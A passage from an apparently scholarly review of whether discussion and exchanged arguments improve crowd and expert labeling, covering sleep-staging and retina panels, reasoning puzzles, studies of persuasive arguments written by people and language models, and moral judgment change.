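The researchers were also surprised that pairs resolved more cases than trios, and suggested that three people have more trouble coordinating. But pairs would resolve more cases even without that trouble if each member independently switched labels with probability *s* and nobody voted "irresolvable". A pair agrees if exactly one person switches, with probability 2*s*(1 − *s*). A trio agrees if only the dissenter switches or only the other two do, with a total probability of *s*(1 − *s*), half that of a pair. The comparison was also unplanned. The pairs were trios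 that had lost a member of the majority, so their members may have differed in other ways.

The model already accounts for fuzzy definitions and contradictory evidence, two of the main things that made sarcasm difficult, so the sarcasm row compares sarcasm cases with relation cases that workers found equally fuzzy and contradictory. The lack of a significant difference there doesn't mean that groups resolved sarcasm and relation cases equally often, and ten texts per task would be weak evidence for that anyway. It does suggest that a requester should look at why people disagree about a particular item before deciding that a whole task is too subjective to discuss.

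All these estimates are probably less certain than their p-values imply. The researchers used a stepwise procedure, which tries combinations of features and keeps the ones that fit best, so it can keep some features by chance.

### Did talking make the answers more accurate?

Schaekermann and colleagues ran two smaller versions of the relation task to separate the effect of discussion from that of reconsidering a label. In one, 24 workers reconsidered their labels alone. In the other, 26 workers saw how their group had voted before reconsidering, but didn't discuss it. The comparison used the 25 sentences with gold answers.

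Workers who talked scored significantly higher than workers in either of the two groups that didn't, and higher than the first labels, collected before any reconsideration. The groups that didn't talk didn't differ detectably from each other or from the first labels. This is good evidence that the content of the conversation mattered, because more practice, or learning that two people disagreed with them, should have helped those groups as well. With about 25 workers in each group, though, the study could easily have missed a small improvement.

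The size of the gain from talking is harder to judge, because the researchers left every "irresolvable" answer out of the score. Suppose a worker gets six of ten sentences right at first. During the discussion they correct none of their four mistakes, but mark three of them "irresolvable". Six of their seven remaining answers are now right, so their accuracy rises from 60% to 86% without a single correction. Withdrawing a wrong answer is useful, but a requester who needs a label for every sentence would still have three to fill in. Schaekermann and colleagues published the original and revised labels along with the chats, so others can check how often this happened. (Other researchers have since used the dataset to test a language model as a discussion partner.)

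The score was F1, which combines the share of a worker's "yes" answers that are right with the share of the true "yes" sentences that the worker finds. Correct "no" answers do not count toward it. If 20 of the 25 sentences expressed the relation, someone who answered "yes" to everything would score 0.89 out of 1. A discussion that merely made people readier to say "yes" could therefore raise the score, as with MicroTalk's all-true sentences.

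A further regression covered only resolved cases with gold answers and modeled whether the group had agreed on the right label. Groups were right more often if members cited missing context, and less often if members said the case needed expertise. The estimates are imprecise, but the pattern makes sense. The guidelines have a rule for missing context that a worker can quote, whereas three people who all lack the necessary knowledge can agree on an answer without discussion making them any better informed.

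### Half a dollar for agreeing

Workers also had a financial reason to agree. Schaekermann and colleagues offered a 50-cent bonus for each disputed case on which the whole group chose the expert answer, which could be "irresolvable". Few cases had an expert answer, so they ended up paying the bonus to every group that agreed on one of the two ordinary labels.

A stage paid only a dollar, and one case could be worth half that much. A worker who held out alone would have lost the bonus for everyone, including themselves. The private vote didn't fully prevent this pressure to agree, because members could settle on an answer in the chat first.

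Some workers may have changed their label only to earn the bonus, so the resolved cases are less convincing evidence that discussion changed minds. The bonus makes the unresolved cases more convincing evidence of real disagreement, because workers who refuse to agree even when agreeing might earn them money probably do disagree, or else have stopped paying attention.

The researchers also tested for groupthink, which they defined as members blindly following the majority. Among 136 groups that started with a two-to-one split, they compared the number in which everyone ended up on the majority's original label with the number in which this didn't happen. They found no significant difference (p = 0.44) and concluded that their workflow "effectively discourages groupthink".

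That conclusion doesn't follow, because "all other groups" combines groups in which the lone dissenter persuaded both colleagues with groups that reached no agreement. The reported statistic fits a split of 73 to 63 groups, in either direction. If the majority had won in 63 groups, the dissenter had won in 3, and 70 had reached no agreement, the majority would have won 21 times as often as the dissenter, but the test would still have found no significant difference. The test result would also have been the same if the dissenter had won in 70 groups and only 3 had reached no agreement.

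If majorities win more often than dissenters, that alone doesn't show groupthink, because in a group of three the majority has to convert only one person and the dissenter has to convert two. If every member independently switched at the same rate, the majority would win in at most 15% of groups, but in the study it won in about half. Dissenters may have switched more readily than other members, or groups may have moved together towards one answer. Neither would prove groupthink, since two people who agree may also have the better argument. To distinguish groupthink from persuasion, researchers would have to check whether dissenters switched as often when the majority was wrong.

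### Thirty out of thirty

If crowd workers fail to resolve disagreements because they know too little, experts should be able to resolve nearly all of theirs. Schaekermann, Law and colleagues, in *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, studied this with three certified sleep technologists. A technologist divides a recording of a patient's sleep into 30-second windows and labels each one as awake, rapid-eye-movement (REM) sleep, or one of three stages of non-REM sleep.

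The technologists each labeled 1,920 windows alone and disagreed about 29% of them. They then met in person to discuss 30 of the disputed windows. They had no time limit and could call a case irresolvable, but they reached unanimous agreement on all 30.

Discussion did more than confirm the majority's view. Schaekermann and colleagues compared the final labels with a majority vote and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.54, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If chance alone would make a quarter of the labels match, that corresponds to about 20 matching labels out of 30.

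More worryingly, the technologists differed widely in how well their original labels agreed with the group's final decisions. Two agreed moderately, with kappas of 0.63 and 0.50, but the third had a kappa of 0.02, barely better than chance. The third technologist may have been wrong about most of these windows, or the others may have been better at getting their way. The researchers later reported that their in-person sessions with sleep technologists involved jokes about panel members' grading styles and a bias towards the most dominant or seemingly most expert members. The inventors of the Delphi method had kept their experts apart to avoid such bias.

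Some disputes needed little argument. The technologists had often scaled the signals differently on their screens, so the same wave looked large to one and small to another. Three of the 30 cases were resolved once the group had settled a nearby window.

### When experts had to take turns

*Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger study in which the experts did not meet. The researchers divided 36 sleep experts into 12 panels of three, and each panel labeled one patient's night of sleep. The experts first labeled everything alone, then took turns reviewing the disputed windows online, without knowing who the others were. They had to support each label in this review with at least one of 36 rules from the official guidelines, and they could read the reasons that earlier panel members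 had left.

The panels disagreed about 4,543 of 10,349 windows, or 44%. After each expert had taken one turn, 1,667 of those disputes remained, or 37%. Full agreement rose from 56% of all windows to 84%. One expert said, "Sometimes I still disagreed. Other times I changed my perspective."

Some of the 37% of expert disputes that remained may be resolvable, because these experts had little chance to argue. Whoever went first couldn't answer objections from those who followed. The pay assumed about three hours for the initial labeling and one review, or about nine seconds per decision for an average of 862 windows and 379 disputes per panel. By contrast, the three technologists who met in person could discuss each window until they were satisfied. But the online experts couldn't pressure one another by being senior or loud, so their agreements are probably more sincere. The share of disputes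 that would remain after a long, anonymous discussion may lie between zero and 37%.

Schaekermann and colleagues also looked for features that predicted a lasting dispute. The strongest was that some panel members cited slow-wave activity, the large, slow brain waves typical of deep sleep, in their reasons and others didn't. This feature largely describes the dispute it is supposed to predict, because experts who choose different sleep stages have to cite different rules, and different rules mention different waves. Guideline writers can still use it to see which rule causes the most trouble.

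Panels that mixed experts with more and less than five years' experience had more disputes at the start and were more likely to leave them unresolved. Panels whose members had different credentials were less likely to leave disputes unresolved. There were only 12 panels, and only six of the 36 experts lacked the main credential, so a single panel that rarely reached agreement could account for much of either result.

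The discussions significantly lowered the proportion of sleep that the panels labeled as REM, a measure doctors use in assessing Parkinson's disease and other conditions. Nobody knows whether the new figures are more accurate, because expert judgment is the only standard for labeling sleep stages.

### Agreement as the answer key

Specialists who grade retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease have the same problem. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) note that experts usually regard discussion until full consensus as the best source of reference answers. In their comparison, graders also found more cases of disease through discussion than by majority vote, according to a summary by Schaekermann and colleagues.

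*Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (Schaekermann, Cai and colleagues, 2020) describes a later project at Google in which three retina specialists independently agreed on 329 of 499 images and discussed the other 170 online. They took turns for up to 15 rounds, or five turns each, which gave them far more opportunity to reply than the sleep panels had. Schaekermann's dissertation on the retina and sleep studies, *Human-AI Interaction in the Presence of Ambiguity*, reports that making retina experts organise their arguments more strictly saved effort without making the results less reliable.

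When the panel's consensus becomes the gold answer, researchers can't use it to check whether the panel was right, but they can check whether the specialists' reasons make sense to people outside the panel. Schaekermann and colleagues had ten less specialised eye-care professionals label 36 difficult images and then showed all of them which labels were wrong. Some also read the specialists' discussions of those images.

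The readers reported a better understanding of the right diagnoses. On 36 new images, they were significantly more accurate for one of the four eye diseases tested. This is modest evidence that the discussions contained reasons other people could use, and weren't just a record of who gave in. But there were only ten readers, and the specialists who wrote the discussions also wrote the answer key.

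Greater expertise can't help when the labels don't fit the data. One of the most common reasons the three sleep technologists disagreed was that a single 30-second window contained more than one sleep stage. Schaekermann and colleagues point out that the brain can take minutes to pass from one stage to another, and that different parts of it can be in different stages at once. But the guidelines require one label per window. Two experts can see the same waves, understand each other and still choose different labels because they disagree about which stage should count.

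Workers who keep discussing such a window may eventually agree, but mainly out of fatigue. A new rule for mixed windows would settle all similar cases at once. The sarcasm task would have benefited from a definition for the same reason. Schaekermann and colleagues suggest using the record of workers' discussions to revise guidelines, which would make even discussions that ended without agreement useful to the requester.

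## Do persuasive but wrong arguments spread?

Wrong arguments almost never persuade people in experiments with logic puzzles, where readers can check the reasoning. They persuade people much more often when the task is to judge trivia, news headlines or common-sense questions, even if participants earn money for correct answers. Labeling tasks range between these extremes, so exchanging reasons can raise accuracy on one task and lower it on another.

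### What repeated argument does to accuracy

When everyone reads an opposing reason, the share of workers who are right goes from *p* to *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*c*, where *c* is the correction rate and *m* the misleading rate. The share rises if *p* is below *c*/(*c* + *m*), which is equivalent to the condition given earlier as a ratio of the two rates. In an early version of MicroTalk, bad arguments persuaded nearly as many workers as good ones did, so the gains and losses almost cancelled out.

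In an invented example, 60% of workers start out right, and each exchange corrects 40% of the wrong ones (*c* = 0.4) and misleads 15% of the right ones (*m* = 0.15). Accuracy is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.67 after one exchange and about 0.70 after two. Further exchanges bring it closer to *c*/(*c* + *m*), here 0.4/0.55 or about 0.73, but never past it. Each exchange multiplies the remaining gap to that limit by 1 − *c* − *m*, which is 0.45 here.

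The limit doesn't depend on where the crowd starts. With the same two rates, a crowd that is 90% right gets worse:

| Start | Correction rate | Misleading rate | After one round | After two rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 15% | 67% | 70% | 73% |
| 90% | 40% | 15% | 81% | 76% | 73% |
| 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 45% | 40% |

All these numbers are illustrative. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives the same limit for language models that repeatedly revise their own answers. In each round the model is given only its latest answer, so constant rates are a reasonable assumption. But workers remember what they have read. Those who are still wrong after reading a good argument were not persuaded by it, so a second round will probably correct fewer of them.

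Average accuracy can also rise while accuracy on some items falls. Suppose that MicroTalk's stored wrong argument misleads 5% of the workers who were initially right on three quarters of the items, and 45% on the remaining quarter. The average misleading rate is still 15%, and average accuracy still rises from 60% to 67%. But on the items with the persuasive wrong argument, accuracy falls to 49%, so a majority vote that would probably have been right is now about as likely to be wrong as right.

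### When the truth wins

The best evidence for exchanging reasons comes from problems with a provable answer, such as the Wason card task. Groups don't always reach the 80% success rate mentioned earlier, but they reached 50 to 70% in three studies that *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* cites. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found that a counterintuitive right answer spread through large groups when people could discuss the problem, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

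In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) reduced the exchange to a single written argument, much as a crowd workflow does. In one experiment, 215 Mechanical Turk workers read that Paul is looking at Linda, Linda is looking at Patrick, Paul is married and Patrick is not. They had to decide whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one.

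Most people answer that it's impossible to tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. The right answer is yes, because if she is married, she is looking at the unmarried Patrick, and if she isn't, the married Paul is looking at her. Workers gave an answer and a reason, then read an earlier participant's argument for the other answer and could change their answer.

Another experiment gave 42 students in Paris three number puzzles. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. (The ball costs 5 cents, though almost everyone thinks of 10 first.) The results were lopsided:

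| Puzzle and arguments | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Number puzzles, one opposing argument | 18 of 40 | 0 of 35 |
| Marriage puzzle, one opposing argument | 65 of 166 | 0 of 19 |
| Marriage puzzle, opposing argument picked at random from five | 41 of 83 | 0 of 20 |
| Marriage puzzle, an argument for each side | 21 of 50 | 0 of 5 |

Few of the 65 workers who switched in the main marriage experiment were just deferring to a stranger, since 62 could then explain the answer correctly. Workers who were more certain of their wrong answer gave it up about as often as less certain ones (42% and 36%, not a significant difference).

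Trouche and colleagues also tested whether the winning argument persuaded people only because it sounded good. They changed the puzzle to ask whether a married person is looking at another married person, which makes "cannot be determined" the right answer, and showed the same arguments to new workers. Only 1 of 26 people with the right answer was persuaded by the argument that had been so effective on the original puzzle.

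The same pattern held in face-to-face groups. In 11 groups of students, at least one member had solved the marriage puzzle alone, and all 11 groups adopted the right answer. In four of them, the most confident member had initially been wrong.

A requester still can't expect a misleading rate of zero. Even for these puzzles, 0 out of 74 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. More importantly, Trouche and colleagues counted an answer to the marriage puzzle as right only if the worker also justified it correctly. That suits a study of reasoning, but it excludes lucky guessers. On an item with two labels, about half of those who guess will be right, and they have no good reason to keep their answer when someone argues against it.

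In the marriage puzzle, only 19 of the 185 workers in the main analysis (10%) were right at first. One argument raised that number to 84 (45%), but a majority vote would still have returned the wrong answer.

### Which labels can a worker prove?

Psychologists call a problem demonstrable if people who failed to solve it can recognise the solution when they see it. *The more the merrier?* explains that "truth wins" applies to such problems and may fail where people can't tell a correct solution from an incorrect one. Laughlin and Ellis's 1986 definition, which Trouche and colleagues quote, adds that the person who is right needs enough ability, motivation and time to demonstrate the answer.

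People who can solve a problem can't always show others why their answer is right. Trouche and colleagues gave ten-year-olds a puzzle about a collector who buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. The profit is €20, but many people say €10 because buying the stamp back for more seems to wipe out the first gain. At least one child had the right answer in 13 groups, but only 8 of those groups adopted it. The researchers suspect that the children who were right could do the sum but couldn't explain why €10 was wrong.

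A labeling task has demonstrable answers if a worker who chose the wrong label could check a colleague's reason using only the item and the guidelines. Reading a license plate usually meets this condition because a partner can point to the disputed character. MicroTalk's sentence about Bush also meets it. The sarcasm task does not, because workers had no definition of sarcasm to appeal to. Judging whether a news headline is true also tends not to meet it, because workers would have to look up outside facts to check the reasons.

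Discussion can help even when no one can strictly prove the answer. *Thinking together* cites studies in which it improved lie detection, forecasting and medical diagnosis. Some of the most useful numbers come from peer instruction, a university teaching method in which students answer a question alone, discuss it with a neighbour and answer again.

Tullis and Goldstone (2020), in *Why does peer instruction benefit student learning?*, followed 208 students through 86 questions in their own psychology courses. After discussion, students corrected 28% of their wrong answers and changed 5% of their right answers to wrong ones, and accuracy rose from 65% to 72%. The corresponding rates in earlier studies they cite were 59% and 13% in physics, 57% and 7% in physiology, and 41% and 18% in another study.

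These misleading rates are low partly because most students who were right talked to a neighbour who agreed with them. When partners disagreed, the correction rate was 42% and the misleading rate 21%. In a workflow that shows every worker an opposing reason, every worker faces disagreement. At those rates, the workflow would improve accuracy only if fewer than 67% of workers started out right (0.42/(0.42 + 0.21)). The students began just under that, so showing each of them an opposing answer would have raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point instead of 7.

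Pairing workers at random avoids much of the harm, because in an accurate crowd a worker with the right label rarely meets one with the wrong label. If there are two labels and only disagreeing pairs argue, accuracy changes by *p*(1 − *p*)(*c* − *m*) in each round, so it rises whenever *c* is larger than *m*, however accurate the crowd already is. The crowd in the table that fell from 90% to 81% would instead rise to 92%.

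In Tullis and Goldstone's study, when partners disagreed, the final answer matched the more confident partner's only 58% of the time, so students didn't simply follow whoever was surer. Students had about 4.5 times the odds of keeping an answer if it was right, even after controlling for both partners' confidence. These results may not carry over to crowdsourcing, because lecturers choose questions that have an explanation, while a requester has to label whatever is in the dataset.

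People sometimes switch away from right answers without being persuaded by anyone. *Peer instruction improves comprehension and transfer of physiological concepts* compared discussion with having students explain their answers to themselves. Students who were right at first switched to a wrong answer less often after talking to a partner who was wrong than after explaining alone. The rate of right-to-wrong switches after workers exchange justifications therefore includes ordinary second thoughts, and a requester would need a comparison group that reconsiders alone to separate these from persuasion.

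Confidence may matter more when nobody can prove which answer is right. Koriat (2015), in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*, found that people's confidence follows the answer most others choose, whether or not it is right. On questions that most people get wrong, those who are wrong therefore tend to be more confident. Koriat simulated pairs by taking the more confident person's answer. These pairs beat their better member where the majority was right, but did worse where it was wrong. This is a problem for requesters, because voting fails on items that most workers get wrong, and argument is supposed to help with those items.

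### Arguments against the right answer

*Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) tested arguments on common-sense questions. One question asks where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the right answer is "bedroom". An argument against this answer was that many people share their bedrooms. That describes circumstances in which the answer would be less likely, but adds no evidence about the person in the question.

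The researchers took 100 questions from two datasets, one about social situations and one about general common sense. For each question they used the right answer and one wrong one, and had the language model GPT-4o write arguments for and against both. They then collected 3,000 ratings of how plausible the answers were, on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely):

| Answer | No argument | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
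|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, social questions | 4.11 | 3.84 | 2.72 | 3.36 |
| Wrong, social questions | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
| Right, general questions | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 | 3.70 |
| Wrong, general questions | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 | 2.24 |

Arguments for wrong answers raised those answers' ratings by about 0.45 points, and arguments against right answers lowered those answers' ratings by 1.1 to 1.4 points. On the social questions, this put a wrong answer with an argument for it (2.81) slightly ahead of a right answer with an argument against it (2.72). Honest arguments had a much smaller effect than misleading ones. Supporting the right answer and attacking the wrong one widened the gap between their ratings by only 0.2 points on the social questions and hardly at all on the general ones.

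Showing both sides still lowered the scores of the right answers by about 0.7 points. The right answers continued to score higher than the wrong ones on average, but the gap on the social questions shrank from 1.8 points to 1.0.

One weakness of these comparisons is that the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study with different people. The comparisons therefore don't show anyone changing their mind, and the new raters may just have been stricter. That could explain why right answers in the table lost 0.3 to 0.4 points even when the argument supported them. Palta and colleagues suggest another explanation, that arguing for something obvious makes people wonder whether it is obvious.

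If the new raters were stricter by that amount, showing both sides would have lowered the scores of right answers by only 0.2 to 0.5 points. The arguments still had a clear effect in a comparison that leaves out the earlier raters. Right answers shown with an argument for them scored higher than those shown with one against them, by 1.1 points on the social questions and 0.6 on the general ones.

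Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) found in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* that people also made wrong choices, which lower ratings don't necessarily imply. Their quiz takers answered ten questions with two options each, including trivia and forecasts, and earned money for correct answers. Most of them chatted with a persuader, either another person or the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers assigned the persuader a right or wrong answer to argue for. Human persuaders earned money for succeeding.

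People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Accuracy with a human persuader was 78.0% when the persuader argued for the right answer and 62.4% when the persuader argued for the wrong one. With Claude as the persuader, the figures were 82.4% and 55.1%.

To estimate roughly how such arguments would affect a crowd workflow, assume that arguments for the right answer only ever help and arguments for the wrong one only ever hurt. Under that assumption, the human persuaders corrected about 26% of the people who would have been wrong and misled about 11% of those who would have been right. If every worker in a crowd with 70% accuracy read an argument against their own label, the gain and the loss would each be 7.8 points, so accuracy would stay at 70%. With Claude's arguments, it would fall to 67%.

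Liu's persuaders argued as instructed, whereas a worker who defends a wrong label usually believes it. Sincere wrong arguments may be more or less convincing than deliberate ones. The quiz takers also knew that their partner might not be helpful, but crowd workers may not suspect this.

The study's results suggest that people had trouble judging the arguments on their merits. Persuaders who used more words like "completely" and "totally" tended to persuade their partners more often. People also learned to distrust Claude but not each other. After confidently rejecting one of Claude's wrong arguments, people followed 61% of its later suggestions, down from 73%. With human partners, the share stayed at about 60%.

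### Do reasons make a wrong label worse?

A bare label could also mislead a worker, so the reason may not be to blame. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, separated the effects of verdicts and reasons. In their experiment, 1,192 people rated the truth of statements from 1 to 5, read feedback from an AI system, and could then revise their ratings. About half the feedback was false. Some people saw only a verdict, and others also saw an explanation written by the early language model GPT-3.

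False verdicts on news headlines misled people more when they came with an explanation. A false verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and an explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a false verdict alone lowered belief by 1.72 points, and an explanation lowered it by another 0.72.

False explanations also changed ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points more than honest ones. That may say little about their quality, since people who already lean towards the truth have less room to move when an honest explanation agrees with them. (The paper's examples also include a strange trivia item. It treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders really are orange.)

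*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested mistakes that weren't meant to deceive, which are closer to what happens among crowd workers. The researchers asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was wrong about 30% of the time. Some also saw its explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

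The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. People followed the model more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none, but the increase seemed to come at least as much from wrong predictions as from right ones. More persuasive wording brought no further increase. Participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, which should have made bad advice easier to notice.

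These experiments mostly used arguments from language models, which write longer and more polished text than a worker paid five cents a task. Liu's human persuaders typed only about 14 words per question and still moved people in both directions, so persuasion doesn't require polish. The difference between puzzles and quizzes fits the idea of demonstrability, because readers of the marriage puzzle, unlike readers of a news headline, had everything they needed to reject a bad argument.

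### What a requester can do about it

It is hard to know which traits to filter workers for. MicroTalk's writing test selected people who gained more from opposing arguments, but this was tested only on twenty sentences that all had the same answer. Danry and colleagues found no sign that cognitive reflection, measured with puzzles like the bat and ball, protected people from false explanations of headlines. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more after a false explanation. A requester who selects workers by asking whether they know the subject may therefore end up with a more gullible crowd.

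Selecting arguments for their persuasiveness can backfire, because the arguments that changed the most minds in the past may be the clearest ones or just the most confident. Screening out illogical arguments is safer, but it mainly removes arguments that readers already resist. In Danry and colleagues' data, false explanations raised belief in false headlines by 0.35 points less when they didn't logically support their verdict. Valid arguments from false premises are more dangerous, and finding them requires checking their facts.

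Showing workers an argument for each side does no visible harm when they can verify the answer. In the marriage puzzle, it corrected 42% of wrong answers, about as many as a single opposing argument did, and none of the few people who were already right switched. With common-sense questions, seeing both sides removed only 40 to 46% of the damage that an opposing argument did alone. MicroTalk also tested showing both sides before workers chose a label and found no gain in accuracy. Showing both sides is an easy precaution, but it works best on questions where wrong arguments are least dangerous.

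Asking for checkable evidence follows most directly from the idea of demonstrability. A worker would have to quote the words in the item and name the rule that supports the label, so that readers can check both. The changed marriage puzzle supports this indirectly, because almost nobody accepted a bad argument when they could compare it with the facts in front of them. However, none of these experiments compared justifications that had to cite evidence with ones that didn't. The requirement also takes effort, and MicroTalk's designers dropped a form with numbered rules because it was cumbersome. Requiring a single quotation might be a reasonable compromise.

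Paying for correct revisions gives workers a reason to read carefully without rewarding them for giving in, as a bonus for agreement would. But Liu and colleagues' quiz takers earned money for correct answers and still lost 8 to 15 points to deceptive persuaders. The money may have reduced the loss, but the experiment had no unpaid group for comparison. The requester also needs gold answers to know which revisions to pay for.

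Those gold items may be more useful for measuring the two rates. The requester can show a wrong argument to workers who label a gold item correctly and a right argument to those who don't, then count how many in each group switch. If the misleading rate measured on 100 workers who start out right is 15%, its margin of error is about 7 points. With that rate and a correction rate of 40%, the exchange should help on items where fewer than 73% of workers start out right.

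When an item has no gold answer, the requester has to guess how accurate the initial labels are from how much workers agree. Skipping the exchange when nine in ten agree would protect easy items, where argument does the most harm, but it would also leave the wrong label in place whenever that majority is wrong.

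## Do people change a moral judgment when shown opposing reasons?

Most people keep their moral judgment after reading reasons against it. In the most relevant experiments, fewer than one in ten switched sides. About as many switched after learning only that a crowd was divided, so researchers can't assume that workers who revise a moral label were persuaded by a reason.

### Scoring a switch with no answer key

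Suppose 100 workers judge whether a father may read his teenage daughter's messages. Sixty say it is acceptable and forty say it is wrong. Each worker then reads a reason for the opposite view. Six of the sixty switch to "wrong" and two of the forty switch to "acceptable", which leaves a split of 56 to 44.

The eight switches give a correction rate of 10% and a misleading rate of 5% if reading the messages is wrong, and the two rates are swapped if it is acceptable. Without a gold answer, the requester can't tell which rate is which, and hiring more workers would only make both numbers more precise.

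A researcher can count how many workers change their label, and in which direction. Asking for confidence before and after workers see the opposing reasons identifies those who keep their label but become less sure of it. Asking again a week later shows whether a change lasted. These methods don't measure accuracy, because people can be confident and consistent about a bad judgment.

Factual mistakes can be checked against a gold answer even when the moral question has none. For example, a worker may think the daughter is 25 until a colleague points out that the item gives her age as 14. This correction may also change the worker's verdict, since people revise moral judgments when they learn more about the situation, as *Moral judgements of fairness-related actions are flexibly updated* reports. A requester could score the facts that workers rely on separately from their verdicts.

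### Seven reasons against

Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, gave people moral dilemmas with two options. After choosing one, participants evaluated reasons for their own choice, reasons for the other option, or both, and then chose again. Those who read only opposing reasons switched more often than those who read only supporting ones, but the effects were consistently small. People were more likely to keep their choice than to change it, whichever reasons they had read.

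Ahmadi (2019), in *Ineffectiveness of Rational Reasons in Changing Moral Decisions*, used the same design and one of the same dilemmas, in which people decide whether to smother a baby. The 765 participants were volunteers from in and around Tehran. There were seven reasons for each option, and participants rated how good each reason was before choosing again:

| Reasons read | Participants | Changed their choice |
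|---|---|---|
| Supporting their choice | 248 | 2% |
| Opposing their choice | 258 | 7% |
| Both | 259 | 5% |

The 2% is a rough baseline, because those people read no argument for the other option. The opposing reasons therefore led about five more people in every hundred to change their judgment (p = 0.009). The difference between 7% and 5% could easily be chance. For comparison, a single opposing argument corrected 39% of the wrong answers to the marriage puzzle.

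The switches also largely cancelled out. Among people who read opposing reasons, the share who would smother the baby rose from 48.1% to 48.8%. About 18 people in that group changed their choice, so roughly ten must have moved towards smothering and eight away from it. A requester who compared only the totals before and after would see almost no change.

Ahmadi and Stanley and colleagues also report that people's first choice explained most of the variation in their second, while the reasons explained very little. This adds less than it seems to, because if 95% of people repeat their choice, the first choice is bound to predict the second.

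### Bias, or a reason for the first choice?

In Stanley and colleagues' experiments, people rated the reasons for their own choice more favourably than the reasons against it, regardless of how they said they had made it. The researchers attribute at least part of people's resistance to changing their judgments to this "biased, motivated evaluation". Ahmadi found the same pattern in Tehran, where 53% of participants said they had chosen by feeling and 46% by reasoning.

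But people may choose an option because they already find the reasons for it convincing, and they would still rate those reasons highly afterwards. A difference in ratings after the choice could reflect the views that led to the choice rather than an attempt to defend it.

*Resistance to Position Change, Motivated Reasoning, and Polarization* (Stanley, Henne and colleagues, 2019) used nearly the same procedure as an earlier study, with 3,001 Mechanical Turk workers and five political issues, including fracking and drone strikes. Of the 1,000 people who read eight reasons for each side, 85 changed their position. The rest rated their own side's reasons, on average, about 1.8 points higher than the opposing reasons on a nine-point scale.

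Of those who kept their position, 234 said that their first choice had been an immediate reaction and that no reasons had affected it. They still rated their own side's reasons about 1.4 points higher. Memory of earlier deliberation is a weaker explanation for their ratings, which supports the researchers' view that people defend a choice once they have made it. But the ratings could also follow from people's values. Someone who cares a lot about animals may recoil from animal testing without thinking, then find the argument about suffering the best on the list. Calling that person's ratings biased assumes that a fair reader would weigh the arguments differently.

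The political study also found that people who kept their position often became more confident in it after reading both sides. Showing workers balanced reasons may therefore not make them more tentative.

The gold standard was very different from the other issues. Across all groups, 18% of people changed their position on whether to return to it, compared with 5% on drone strikes. The published counts and effect sizes imply that the figure was roughly 35% among people who read only opposing reasons. Many of them probably had no settled view to begin with. Of the people who read both sides on the gold standard and kept their position, 42% had based it on no reasons, compared with 18 to 27% for the other issues.

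The result suggests that resistance depends on the question, although monetary policy isn't a typical moral item. Workers judging unfamiliar conduct might revise more readily than people facing a famous dilemma. *Moral Inferences* likewise describes people changing their minds on a moral issue after a strong argument, but group discussions of moral dilemmas don't reliably converge.

These experiments may overstate or understate how often workers in a crowd workflow would change their judgments. A MicroTalk worker reads one paragraph from a stranger, which should persuade fewer people than seven or eight reasons chosen by a researcher. But a well-matched justification might answer a worker's specific reason, which a prepared list can't do. Ahmadi also points out that participants chose again immediately after reading, so the study would miss anyone who changed their mind later.

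### Fifty-eight people say it's fine

A worker who reads "it's wrong, because she has a right to privacy" learns a reason and also that somebody disagrees. Two online experiments from 2017 help separate the influence of the reason from that of the disagreement. Mechanical Turk workers read about a family who ate their dead pet dog, or about passengers in a sinking lifeboat who sacrificed an overweight, injured man or woman. They rated the conduct from 0 (completely acceptable) to 10 (completely condemnable).

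In the first experiment, some workers learned that 58 earlier participants had called the family's conduct acceptable, and others that 58 had called it condemnable. For the lifeboat story, the number was 65. These counts were true, but the researchers didn't mention how many people had taken the opposite view. The two groups' average ratings differed by about 1.3 points for each story. The average for workers who saw no count was in between and didn't differ significantly from either group's.

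The second experiment attached a justification to the count. Some workers read a reasoned one, for example that the passengers had no right to decide who should be thrown off. Others read an emotional one that called the passengers barbaric. The figures below are average movements towards the displayed opinion, relative to workers who saw no opinion:

| What workers saw | Dog story | Lifeboat story |
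|---|---|---|
| A count alone | 0.65 points | 0.63 points |
| A count and a reasoned justification | 1.09 points | 0.86 points |
| A count and an emotional justification | 0.27 points | 0.08 points |

In the second experiment, reasoned justifications had a significantly larger effect than emotional ones. The top row comes from the first experiment, which used different workers and slightly different counts, so the comparison with it is rough. Taken at face value, the count alone produced a shift of about 0.6 points, a reasoned justification added 0.2 to 0.4 points, and an emotional outburst mostly cancelled the shift. Workers apparently pay attention to a justification's content, but more than half of the shift seen with a reasoned justification would have happened without it.

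Participants in these experiments saw other people's opinions before giving their own judgment. The experiments therefore measured influence on a first judgment, and people who have already committed to one may be harder to persuade.

### Changing a verdict without an argument

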